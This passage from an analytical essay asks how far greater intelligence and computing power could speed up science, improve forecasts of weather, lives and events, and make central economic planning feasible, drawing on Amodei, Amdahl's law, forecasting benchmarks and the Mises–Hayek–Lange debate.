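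*Think Twice* also suggests that people need surprisingly little data to reach the right conclusion. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture only six pixels by seven. They recognised him because they had seen portraits of him before, so the example shows the value of existing knowledge at least as much as the power of clever thinking.

The best argument in the reply is that a superior mind might choose experiments so well that it learns from ten what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. *Think Twice* gives no evidence for that ratio, but scientists differ in how well they choose experiments, and a machine could be better than any of them. Running tests in parallel has clearer limits. Thousands of tests on cells this week won't reveal what a drug does to a person over five years, and researchers can't run two experiments at the same time if they need the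 result of one to design the other.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei uses an idea from economics to ask what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force with plenty of pilots but too few planes gains nothing by training more pilots. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five limits on what they could do.

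| Limit | Example | What more intelligence might change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate | Tests in a dish could replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too little data to choose between their theories | AI could speed up building a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Very little for long-range prediction, though new instruments can isolate a single effect |
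| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Trials could become simpler, if people agreed |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, and thinks the important question is how quickly. For biology, he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. A small number of researchers make most of them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and most do not depend on one another.

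These arguments are reasonable, but they draw on a list of successes. Some researchers succeed repeatedly because they have well-equipped laboratories, and most discoveries look overdue once somebody has made them.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because running more experiments at once doesn't make each one shorter. If a hundred laboratories each start a two-year experiment at the same time, they will have no results after one year and a hundred results after two.

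### A ten-year project

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time allows. If the part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is now called Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with three years of thinking and seven of waiting for results, so that p is 0.3. If the researchers think ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years, a speed-up of 1.37. If they think infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/0.7, or 1.43. They still have to wait seven years.

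Waiting time is fixed in the law, but good judgement can shorten it. Suppose the seven years are spent on one-year trials, run one after another until one succeeds, each with a one-in-seven chance of success. The researchers will need seven trials on average, but only three if better thinking raises the chance to one in three. They could also run seven trials at the same time. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 66 per cent if each has a one-in-seven chance, and 94 per cent if each has a one-in-three chance.

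| Change | Years of thinking | Average years of waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 1.37 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 7 | 1.43 |
| …and one trial in three succeeds | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
| …or seven trials run at once, at the old odds | 0 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| …or seven trials run at once and one in three succeeds | 0 | 1.06 | 9.4 |

Choosing better trials and running them at the same time therefore matter much more than thinking quickly. Running them at the same time also requires more trials, about 10.6 on average instead of seven at the old odds. The project can't become more than ten times faster while a single trial takes a year. To make it a hundred times faster, the researchers would have to finish everything in 37 days.

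### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for this effect because AI already does much of one stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, counting commits (saved sets of changes) and releases (packaged versions of a program).

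Tools that complete lines of code as a developer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. With all these tools, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases.

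Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

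People may not use the extra programs. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total app use. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them.

The study has some weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and those who did may have been about to get busier anyway, although the researchers matched them on earlier activity. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. More importantly, software development doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, as some biology experiments do. The delay comes from people reading code, and AI systems that wrote more reliable code or reviewed it well could remove much of it. The study is evidence that a bottleneck can absorb most of a large gain, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck will last.

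### Ways round the waiting

Critics of Amodei say that he underestimates how far a superior mind could get round the limits he describes. They argue that he pictures AI staying only somewhat better than the best people for up to a decade, when it could spend that time designing much better AI. It could also build robots to run laboratories and put more thought into avoiding each delay than humanity has ever put into any subject. They don't see how anyone can be confident that the limits can't be avoided.

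Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. This reply nearly assumes the point in dispute. His critics have a similar problem, because a shortcut that nobody has ruled out may still not exist. The history of drug trials is more informative than either argument.

Some trials are slow because the drugs barely work. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large trials to detect the benefit. A trial that compares two groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). That is 400 patients per group if d is 0.2, but only 16 if d is 1. A much better drug would therefore need a much smaller trial. The first Covid vaccines took about nine months to win approval,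 partly because they worked so well and partly because so many people were catching the disease.

Doctors can also measure something that changes sooner. In early trials of HIV drugs, researchers had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. In the 1990s they began measuring the amount of virus in the blood instead, and could see within months whether a drug was working. But substitute measures can mislead. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound until researchers ran a slower trial that counted deaths, and found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

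### Proteins and drugs

Predicting how proteins fold was one of the things that the enthusiasts in Kelly's post expected of a superintelligence, and AI has now done it. But AlphaFold 2 relied on experiments, since it learned from structures that researchers had been adding to a public archive since 1971. Measuring a single structure could take months or years of laboratory work. The judges who tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 also needed laboratories to provide newly measured structures that nobody had published.

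Google DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as were in the original training data. The predictions are less reliable for proteins that change shape, but they have saved biologists a huge number of experiments. The method worked because people had already done many experiments and recorded the results in a consistent form. No comparable archive exists for what new molecules do inside the human body.

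Drug developers who use AI still have to test their drugs in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. The company says it had a candidate about 18 months after choosing the target and began testing it in people after about 30 months. In a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and possible benefit, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The company and its collaborators published the results in June 2025, more than three years after the first human trial started.

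The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlapped. Large trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year because the lungs deteriorate slowly. Skin diseases are quicker to test. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists had designed with the help of computer models, had succeeded in two large trials. Their main results came after 16 weeks.

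Longer trials can also reverse an early result. The company Recursion used image-analysis software to identify an existing compound as a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. After a year, scans of patients on the higher dose looked promising. The improvement did not last with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

In a 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent had passed, much the same as other drugs. Only ten had got that far, so the phase 2 rate could easily change. If it rises, AI will be preventing failed trials, which saves far more time than designing molecules quickly.

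For now, the largest gains come before a drug reaches a patient. AI can already speed up searching old papers, choosing targets, designing molecules and writing the code to analyse results, and robots can test thousands of compounds on cells at once. But physicists who need a bigger accelerator will still have to wait for somebody to build it, and treatments will still take time to act in patients' bodies. Ageing is the hardest case, because it takes decades. Amodei hopes that AI will help to double the human lifespan, and thinks the most important step may be finding a reliable early sign of how fast a person is ageing. He admits that researchers could succeed within ten years and not know it, because nobody would yet have lived long enough to prove it.

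## How far does computing power improve predictions about people and societies?

To choose between plans, a planner has to predict what each would lead to. Suppose a health minister wants to forecast how many hospital beds a new strain of flu will fill in February. Her forecast may be wrong because her computers can't simulate every town, so she relies on a cruder model of the whole country. More computing power would improve that model. The forecast may also be wrong because nobody has taken the blood samples needed to find out how many people are already immune. Even with blood samples from October, it may be wrong because an infected traveller happens to catch a flight in January that he nearly missed, which the samples can't predict.

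### The horizon of a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measurement grow until they ruin the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the laws exactly. Suppose the error starts at e₀ and doubles every D days. After t days it is

e₀ × 2^(t/D).

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, it is useful for

T = D log₂(E/e₀)

days. For example, suppose thermometers are accurate to a tenth of a degree, errors double every two days, and nobody wants a forecast that is five degrees out. The horizon is then 2 × log₂ 50, or about 11 days. Measurements a thousand times better add 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

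Each time computer speed multiplies, a chess program can similarly search a few moves further ahead. But the formula here doesn't include computing speed. A faster computer improves predictions only while the model's approximations cause larger errors than the measurements do.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that there might be a fixed limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because errors in the atmosphere's smallest features grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. If the first halving of the initial error extended the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on, forecasters could never gain more than four days in total, however good their instruments became.

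### Weather beyond two weeks

The traditional limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. It also cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold reduction in today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

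Computers have greatly improved forecasts within that limit. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that machine-learning models trained on past weather now beat conventional simulations on standard measures up to 15 days ahead. When they ran nine of these models for two simulated years, five eventually produced values that grew out of control. One of the steadiest, Aurora, kept producing realistic weather that followed the seasons, and could do so even when started from a picture of a cat. Its weather for a day next year may be typical of the season, but it can't be used to predict whether it will rain that day.

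Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. For 732 forecasts covering 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the model's output matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the mean squared error ten days ahead by 86 per cent. A smaller set of forecasts, tuned over 32 days, stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

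The researchers could adjust the starting conditions this way only because they already knew what the weather had done. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast itself. The new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's errors four days ahead by 62 per cent, but a different model's by only 21 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that large weather patterns may be predictable for longer than two weeks, but nobody yet knows how to find the right starting conditions in advance.

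### Predicting children's lives

Researchers have no equations for how a child's life will turn out, as meteorologists do for moving air, so they look for patterns in records of other children. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this approach, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study of more than 4,000 children born in large American cities around 2000. Its 160 teams had thousands of survey answers about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job.

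The Challenge scored each model by

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. At a score of 0.19, the typical error is still √0.81, or 90 per cent, of what it would be if the model gave every child the average grade. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik and colleagues also found that errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so different teams tended to get the same children wrong.

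Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement and often played video games there. Lola did better than predicted. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, which the survey did not record.

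Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating their average.

They call the variation "irreducible error" and the rest "learning error". A better method or a larger sample reduces only the learning error. "Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because a longer questionnaire could have asked about Lola's neighbour. The term covers whatever a forecaster can't predict from a particular set of data, whether because of missing information or chance.

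Adding questions to a survey can increase the learning error unless researchers also add many more families. The researchers who predicted grades had 12,942 answers per family. If each had been a yes or no, there would have been 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, so no two children would have been alike, and the researchers would have needed a model to work out which differences mattered. A superintelligence might do this much better, but it couldn't have learned of the death of Bella's father from a survey taken before he died.

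### Later attempts

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the same study and tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The procedure typically improved R² by only 0.01 over a formula with a single variable.

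Some things were much easier to predict, mostly ones that change slowly or steadily. This table also includes a result on lifespans from *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, in which the best model predicted ages at death between 76 and 82 for most people.

| Outcome | Best R² | Cut in typical error, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the child's parents are married | 0.63 | 39% |
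| Height at 15 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| School grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Parent's job loss | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Age at death | 0.013 | 0.7% |

Cantrell and colleagues tested only standard methods. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a newer approach that turns each event in a person's life into a sentence and trains an existing language model on those sentences. Because the model already contains a good deal of information about how schooling, work and illness are related, it may need fewer life histories to learn from. That could reduce the learning error, especially in small surveys.

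Better data may help more than better models. Cantrell and colleagues point to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), in which a small survey gave better predictions of who would have a child than a much larger population register. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child.

### Predicting a crowd

A government usually needs to know roughly how many children will do badly at school, not which ones, and the number is much easier to predict. Suppose a million people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of dying this year. An insurer can expect 10,000 deaths without knowing who will die, and the actual number will typically differ from this by about √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 100, which is 1 per cent of the expected total.

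An insurer's method of predicting deaths works only if the deaths are nearly independent. In an epidemic people infect each other, and in a bank panic they copy each other, so errors add up instead of cancelling out. The method is least reliable for events like these, which planners worry about most.

### AI forecasters

AI has improved much faster at forecasting events in the news. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting competitions. In an earlier comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the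 best language model scored 0.101.

By July 2026 that gap had almost closed, as the Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, and others from prediction markets. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions. Overall, it and the superforecasters were too close to separate. If they were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41 per cent of the time.

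The human scores in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the Institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving machines against a fixed human score. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute gives the same warning and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

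On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions had a horizon of about four months and included the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. The winning bot took its developer less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build.

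These placings don't show how large the margin was, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In February, Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Cup also gave the most points to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the outcome for the longest time, which favours a program that can check the news all day. Nobody has yet properly tested AI forecasters on questions that take years to resolve.

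### Is there a floor near human performance?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the lowest achievable error in forecasting is high and that people are already close to it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Heylighen agrees. Narayanan was also one of many co-authors of the paper on the Fragile Families Challenge, where even the best methods gained little.

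A floor of some kind certainly exists. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a chance q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Better forecasting can reduce (p − q)² to zero, but it can't reduce p(1 − p). If every question were about an event with a 9 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster would still score about 0.082, almost exactly what the superforecasters scored. But a mediocre forecaster could get the same score on easier questions, so nobody can tell from the score alone how close the superforecasters came to a perfect forecaster's score on their questions.

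The chance p also depends on what the forecaster knows. Somebody who has seen the generals' plans will put the chance of a coup at nearly 0 or nearly 1, while a newspaper reader can only give a figure in between. The floor is lower for a system with more information, and people don't use all the information that is public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The agent could do a week of his research in half an hour.

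People also differ greatly in how well they forecast. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters' error was evidently well above the lowest achievable level, and superforecasters' error may be too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed, because AI has matched the best human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. But their reason, that people are already near the limit, looks weaker now that AI has caught up partly by reading more. The results of the next few years will be better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated earlier that language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. Starting from 0.081, that rate would lead to perfect prediction in about five years, so progress has to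 slow at some point. If it slows near the superforecasters' score while computing power keeps growing, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably have been right.

### Forecasting the effect of a plan

A planner needs to predict what would happen if people adopted a particular plan, which is harder than forecasting what will happen anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

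Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Riots may be more likely in cities that impose curfews, because mayors impose curfews when they expect riots. A forecaster asked how likely a riot is if there is a curfew should therefore give a high number, but this doesn't mean the curfew would cause one. To score a forecast of the curfew's effect, we would have to know what would have happened in the same city without the curfew.

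### Small advantages

An AI that forecasts only slightly better than people could still gain a lot if its advantage compounds, as Gwern argues about small advantages generally. Suppose it makes a series of even-money bets, wins 52 per cent of them and stakes 2 per cent of its money each time. Its money typically grows by 0.06 per cent per bet. At that rate, its money nearly doubles after 1,000 bets and grows to about 400 times the original amount after 10,000.

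Prediction markets give a rough idea of how well AI predicts events in practice. According to the Hindustan Times article, the company FutureSearch let its AI bet on one such market, Kalshi, and gained 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical bot would earn.

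In trading, the gains from slightly better forecasts compound over thousands of separate bets with quick results, and they depend on other traders continuing to accept bad odds. Those traders will lose money until they leave or buy the same software. A government decides whether to go to war only occasionally, so a slightly better forecast each time has little chance to compound.

### Steering without predicting

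People often manage things they can't predict very far ahead. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Suppose again that errors double every two days, which means they grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41, each day. If somebody corrects a fraction r of the error every day, it changes by a factor of

1.41 × (1 − r)

from one day to the next. This is less than 1 if r is above about 29 per cent. A fairly clumsy correction every day can therefore keep the system on course indefinitely, even though nobody could predict for more than a few weeks where it would go by itself.

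A very fast mind could notice errors sooner and work out better corrections, so it might steer many systems that people can't. But it would need a way to act on those systems, and its actions would have to take effect before the errors grew too large. A central bank, for example, changes interest rates several times a year without knowing where the economy will be in five years. But each change can take a year or more to have its full effect, people adjust their plans when they expect it, and much of the information the bank would like is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers.

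Charles's mother did something similar on a smaller scale. She hadn't predicted his bad term, but when she found out, she stopped him from taking classes in the basement, and he got As in his later years at school. Steering works less well when the damage is permanent. Better support might have helped Bella after her father died, but preventing his death would have required someone to predict it.

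## Could a large enough computer plan an economy?

A central bank sets one important price, the interest rate, and leaves nearly all the others to buyers and sellers. A central planner would have to set the others too, or tell every factory what to make. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could do this well. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) call it a "century-long debate", and for more than half of that time people have asked whether a computer could settle it.

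### A price for steel

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered an economy in which the state owns every factory, machine and raw material. People could still swap the consumer goods they received, and if one cigar regularly traded for five cigarettes, the authorities would learn how people valued them. But nobody would buy or sell steel, so steel would have no price.

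Suppose planners can build a bridge with 100 tonnes of steel and 1,000 hours of labour, or with 60 tonnes and 1,800 hours. The second design saves 40 tonnes but takes 800 more hours, so it is better only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 20 hours of work. A private builder can look up both prices. Planners without prices would have to guess, and they would face similar choices at every stage of making every product. Mises concluded that they could not run production rationally at all.

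Mathematicians later found a way to calculate the missing price. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, whom the Soviet authorities had asked to help plan plywood production, developed what is now called linear programming. Imagine a workshop with 100 kilograms of cotton and 70 hours of machine time. A sheet takes two kilograms and one hour, and a towel takes one kilogram and one hour. The planners value a sheet at three points and a towel at two. If s is the number of sheets and t the number of towels, they want to

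maximise 3s + 2t, with 2s + t ≤ 100 and s + t ≤ 70.

The best plan is 30 sheets and 40 towels, worth 170 points. With one more kilogram of cotton, the workshop could make 31 sheets and 39 towels, worth 171. A kilogram of cotton is therefore worth one point, even though nobody has ever sold any. Economists call this value a shadow price.

Planners could therefore calculate prices for steel or cotton without a market. But to calculate these shadow prices, they must already know what the products are worth, what supplies they have, and how much of each input every production method uses.

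### "So what's the trouble?"

Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve the thousands of equations that a planned economy would involve. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything left over. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that his answer to them would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He compared the market to an old-fashioned computing device, with the drawback that people gain or lose income every time it tries a wrong price.

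But Lange accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market could handle more than a computer could. He also thought that sales in real shops would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

### Twelve million products

Linear programming belongs to P, the class of problems with efficient methods, so planners who use it don't face a combinatorial explosion. The work still grows quickly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the best guarantee for a problem with n quantities to choose and m constraints as a number of steps proportional to

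(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If m is no larger than n, this grows roughly as n³·⁵. A problem with a thousand times as many quantities then takes about 30 billion times as much work.

By one count, the Soviet Union had 12 million products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. Shalizi wrote that a desktop computer could handle that many variables in a few minutes. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. With a thousand places, it would need 12 billion quantities. Even if the original problem took only one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

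The fastest supercomputers now perform a little over 10¹⁸ operations a second. For 12 million products, n³·⁵ is about 6 × 10²⁴, so a machine doing exactly 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 69 days. Including the logarithm, which is about 14 for an accuracy of one part in a million, would raise the time to more than two and a half years. Both estimates leave out the unknown constant in front of the formula. A hundred times as many quantities would take ten million times as long.

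However, the formula gives an upper limit on the work, and real problems usually take much less. A 2012 desktop solved problems of this size in minutes, but at perhaps 10¹¹ operations a second, it would have needed about two million years to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The last column of the table instead starts from five minutes on that desktop and assumes only that the work grows as n³·⁵.

| Quantities to choose | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second, from the formula | Time, from the desktop's performance |
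|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 69 days | under a thousandth of a second |
| 1.2 billion | 1.9 million years | 5 minutes |
| 12 billion (a thousand places) | 6 billion years | 11 days |
| 12 trillion (a thousand places and a thousand dates) | about 2 × 10²⁰ years | about a billion years |

The 11 days is optimistic, because a supercomputer gets its speed from many processors working at once. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) doubted that planning problems could be divided among processors easily. Almost every product needs labour, for example, so a decision about coats affects how much is left for tractors. Since about 2021, researchers have developed linear programming methods that run well on the highly parallel chips used for AI, especially when a moderately accurate answer is enough, but nobody has tried them on a whole economy in this detail.

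Better methods can speed up planning even more than better machines. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made solving it about 1,000 times faster, and better methods made it about 43,000 times faster.

Fixed costs make planning harder. An airline can't fly half a plane from Moscow to Novosibirsk at half the cost, and Shalizi points out that no general method handles such constraints well. These problems are NP-hard, but airlines find good schedules every day, just as good routes can be found for the travelling salesman problem. Calculating a detailed plan for a thousand places may already be possible, though a plan that also specified every delivery date would still be far from feasible.

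### A plan that adds up

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since the 1980s that planners don't need the best possible plan. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) cites a proof that finding an exact market equilibrium can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If so, millions of people trading with one another can't find it either, and it is unfair to demand it of a computer. A workable plan only has to be consistent, so that the steelworks gets enough coal and the mine gets enough steel.

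They illustrate the method with an economy that has to supply consumers with 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Mining coal uses up some coal and iron, and baking bread uses coal and corn, so the planners' first estimate of the coal they need is 24,500 tons. But producing the extra coal and iron takes more coal, which raises the estimate to 29,400 tons, then 31,540, and so on. The estimate rises by less each round and settles at 34,896 tons after 20 rounds.

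Computers can do the arithmetic of planning very quickly. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to do it for an economy with 10 million products. The textbook method would have taken about 1.5 million years. Refining an estimate repeatedly would have taken three years, or 17 minutes if the program skipped the blanks in the table showing which products go into which. Most of the table is blank because each product uses perhaps a hundred others directly. By 2007 they could do the calculation for a million products in 68 seconds on an ordinary computer.

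Shalizi replied that this method adds up what a plan requires after somebody has decided how much of each product to make and how to make it. In the bridge example, the planners would already have chosen a design. To find a good plan, they would have to repeat the calculation for a great many combinations of choices. He is right that a consistent plan can be very wasteful. Still, Soviet planners would have found a consistent plan useful, since their first table of this kind, in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.

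Cottrell and Cockshott would also keep a market for consumer goods. Shops would raise the prices of goods that ran short, and planners would make more of anything that sold for more than the labour it took to make. This is a sensible way to learn what people want, but it means the computer would replace only part of the market.

### The man on the spot

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main difficulty in planning an economy is gathering facts scattered among millions of people, rather than doing the calculation. If one mind had all the facts, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But one manager knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper makes his living by knowing which cargo boats are about to sail half-empty. Official statistics combine such facts, losing details that matter for a particular decision, and may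 come too late to act on.

Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, most without ever learning why. Cockshott and Cottrell object that a manufacturer does need to know why, because he should wait if the miners are on strike but redesign his product if the ore is running out. They are right that people need other information besides prices. But a higher price still gives every user a reason to save tin straight away, even those who never follow mining news.

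Cockshott and Cottrell also think that Hayek's examples are out of date. Airlines have used computers to track empty seats for decades, and the parts list for an Airbus A340, which no one knows in full, is kept in a database. But a seat is easy to record because everyone agrees what counts as one. It is much harder to record a mechanic's feeling that a machine is about to fail. Other knowledge doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice. A shopper may not know whether she would pay an extra £20 for a quieter washing machine until she is standing in front of one.

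People may also have reasons to hide what they know. Suppose the manager of the sheet and towel workshop reports 60 hours of machine time when it has 70, to give himself an easier target. The computer will find the best plan for 60 hours, which is 40 sheets and 20 towels, worth 160 points. The workshop could have produced 170 points' worth, but a faster computer using the same report would only reach the 160-point plan sooner.

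Soviet managers had strong reasons to make their figures look good, because their careers depended on them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, points out that a factory judged on quantity would do better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. Cockshott and Cottrell, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, accept that planners need the right incentives as well as the right computers. Shalizi slightly overstates the problem when he says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies, because economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them. But these auctions work by making the winner pay, so they bring back part of the market.

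### Does machine learning change the answer?

Databases hold what people have chosen to write down, but a machine that learns from experience might learn some of what they left out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this is a reason to reconsider Hayek. At present, a head office has to let a local manager make decisions if only he knows the customers. If AI learned what he knows by watching him work, and could also interpret reports from every branch, head office could make those decisions itself. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

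But they also expect this kind of centralisation to weaken people's reasons to learn new skills. The manager learned about his customers partly because the knowledge made him valuable. If the company can copy that knowledge and do without him, his successor has less reason to learn about the customers. A planner could then end up with excellent but outdated knowledge, unless the AI can keep learning about the customers without a manager.

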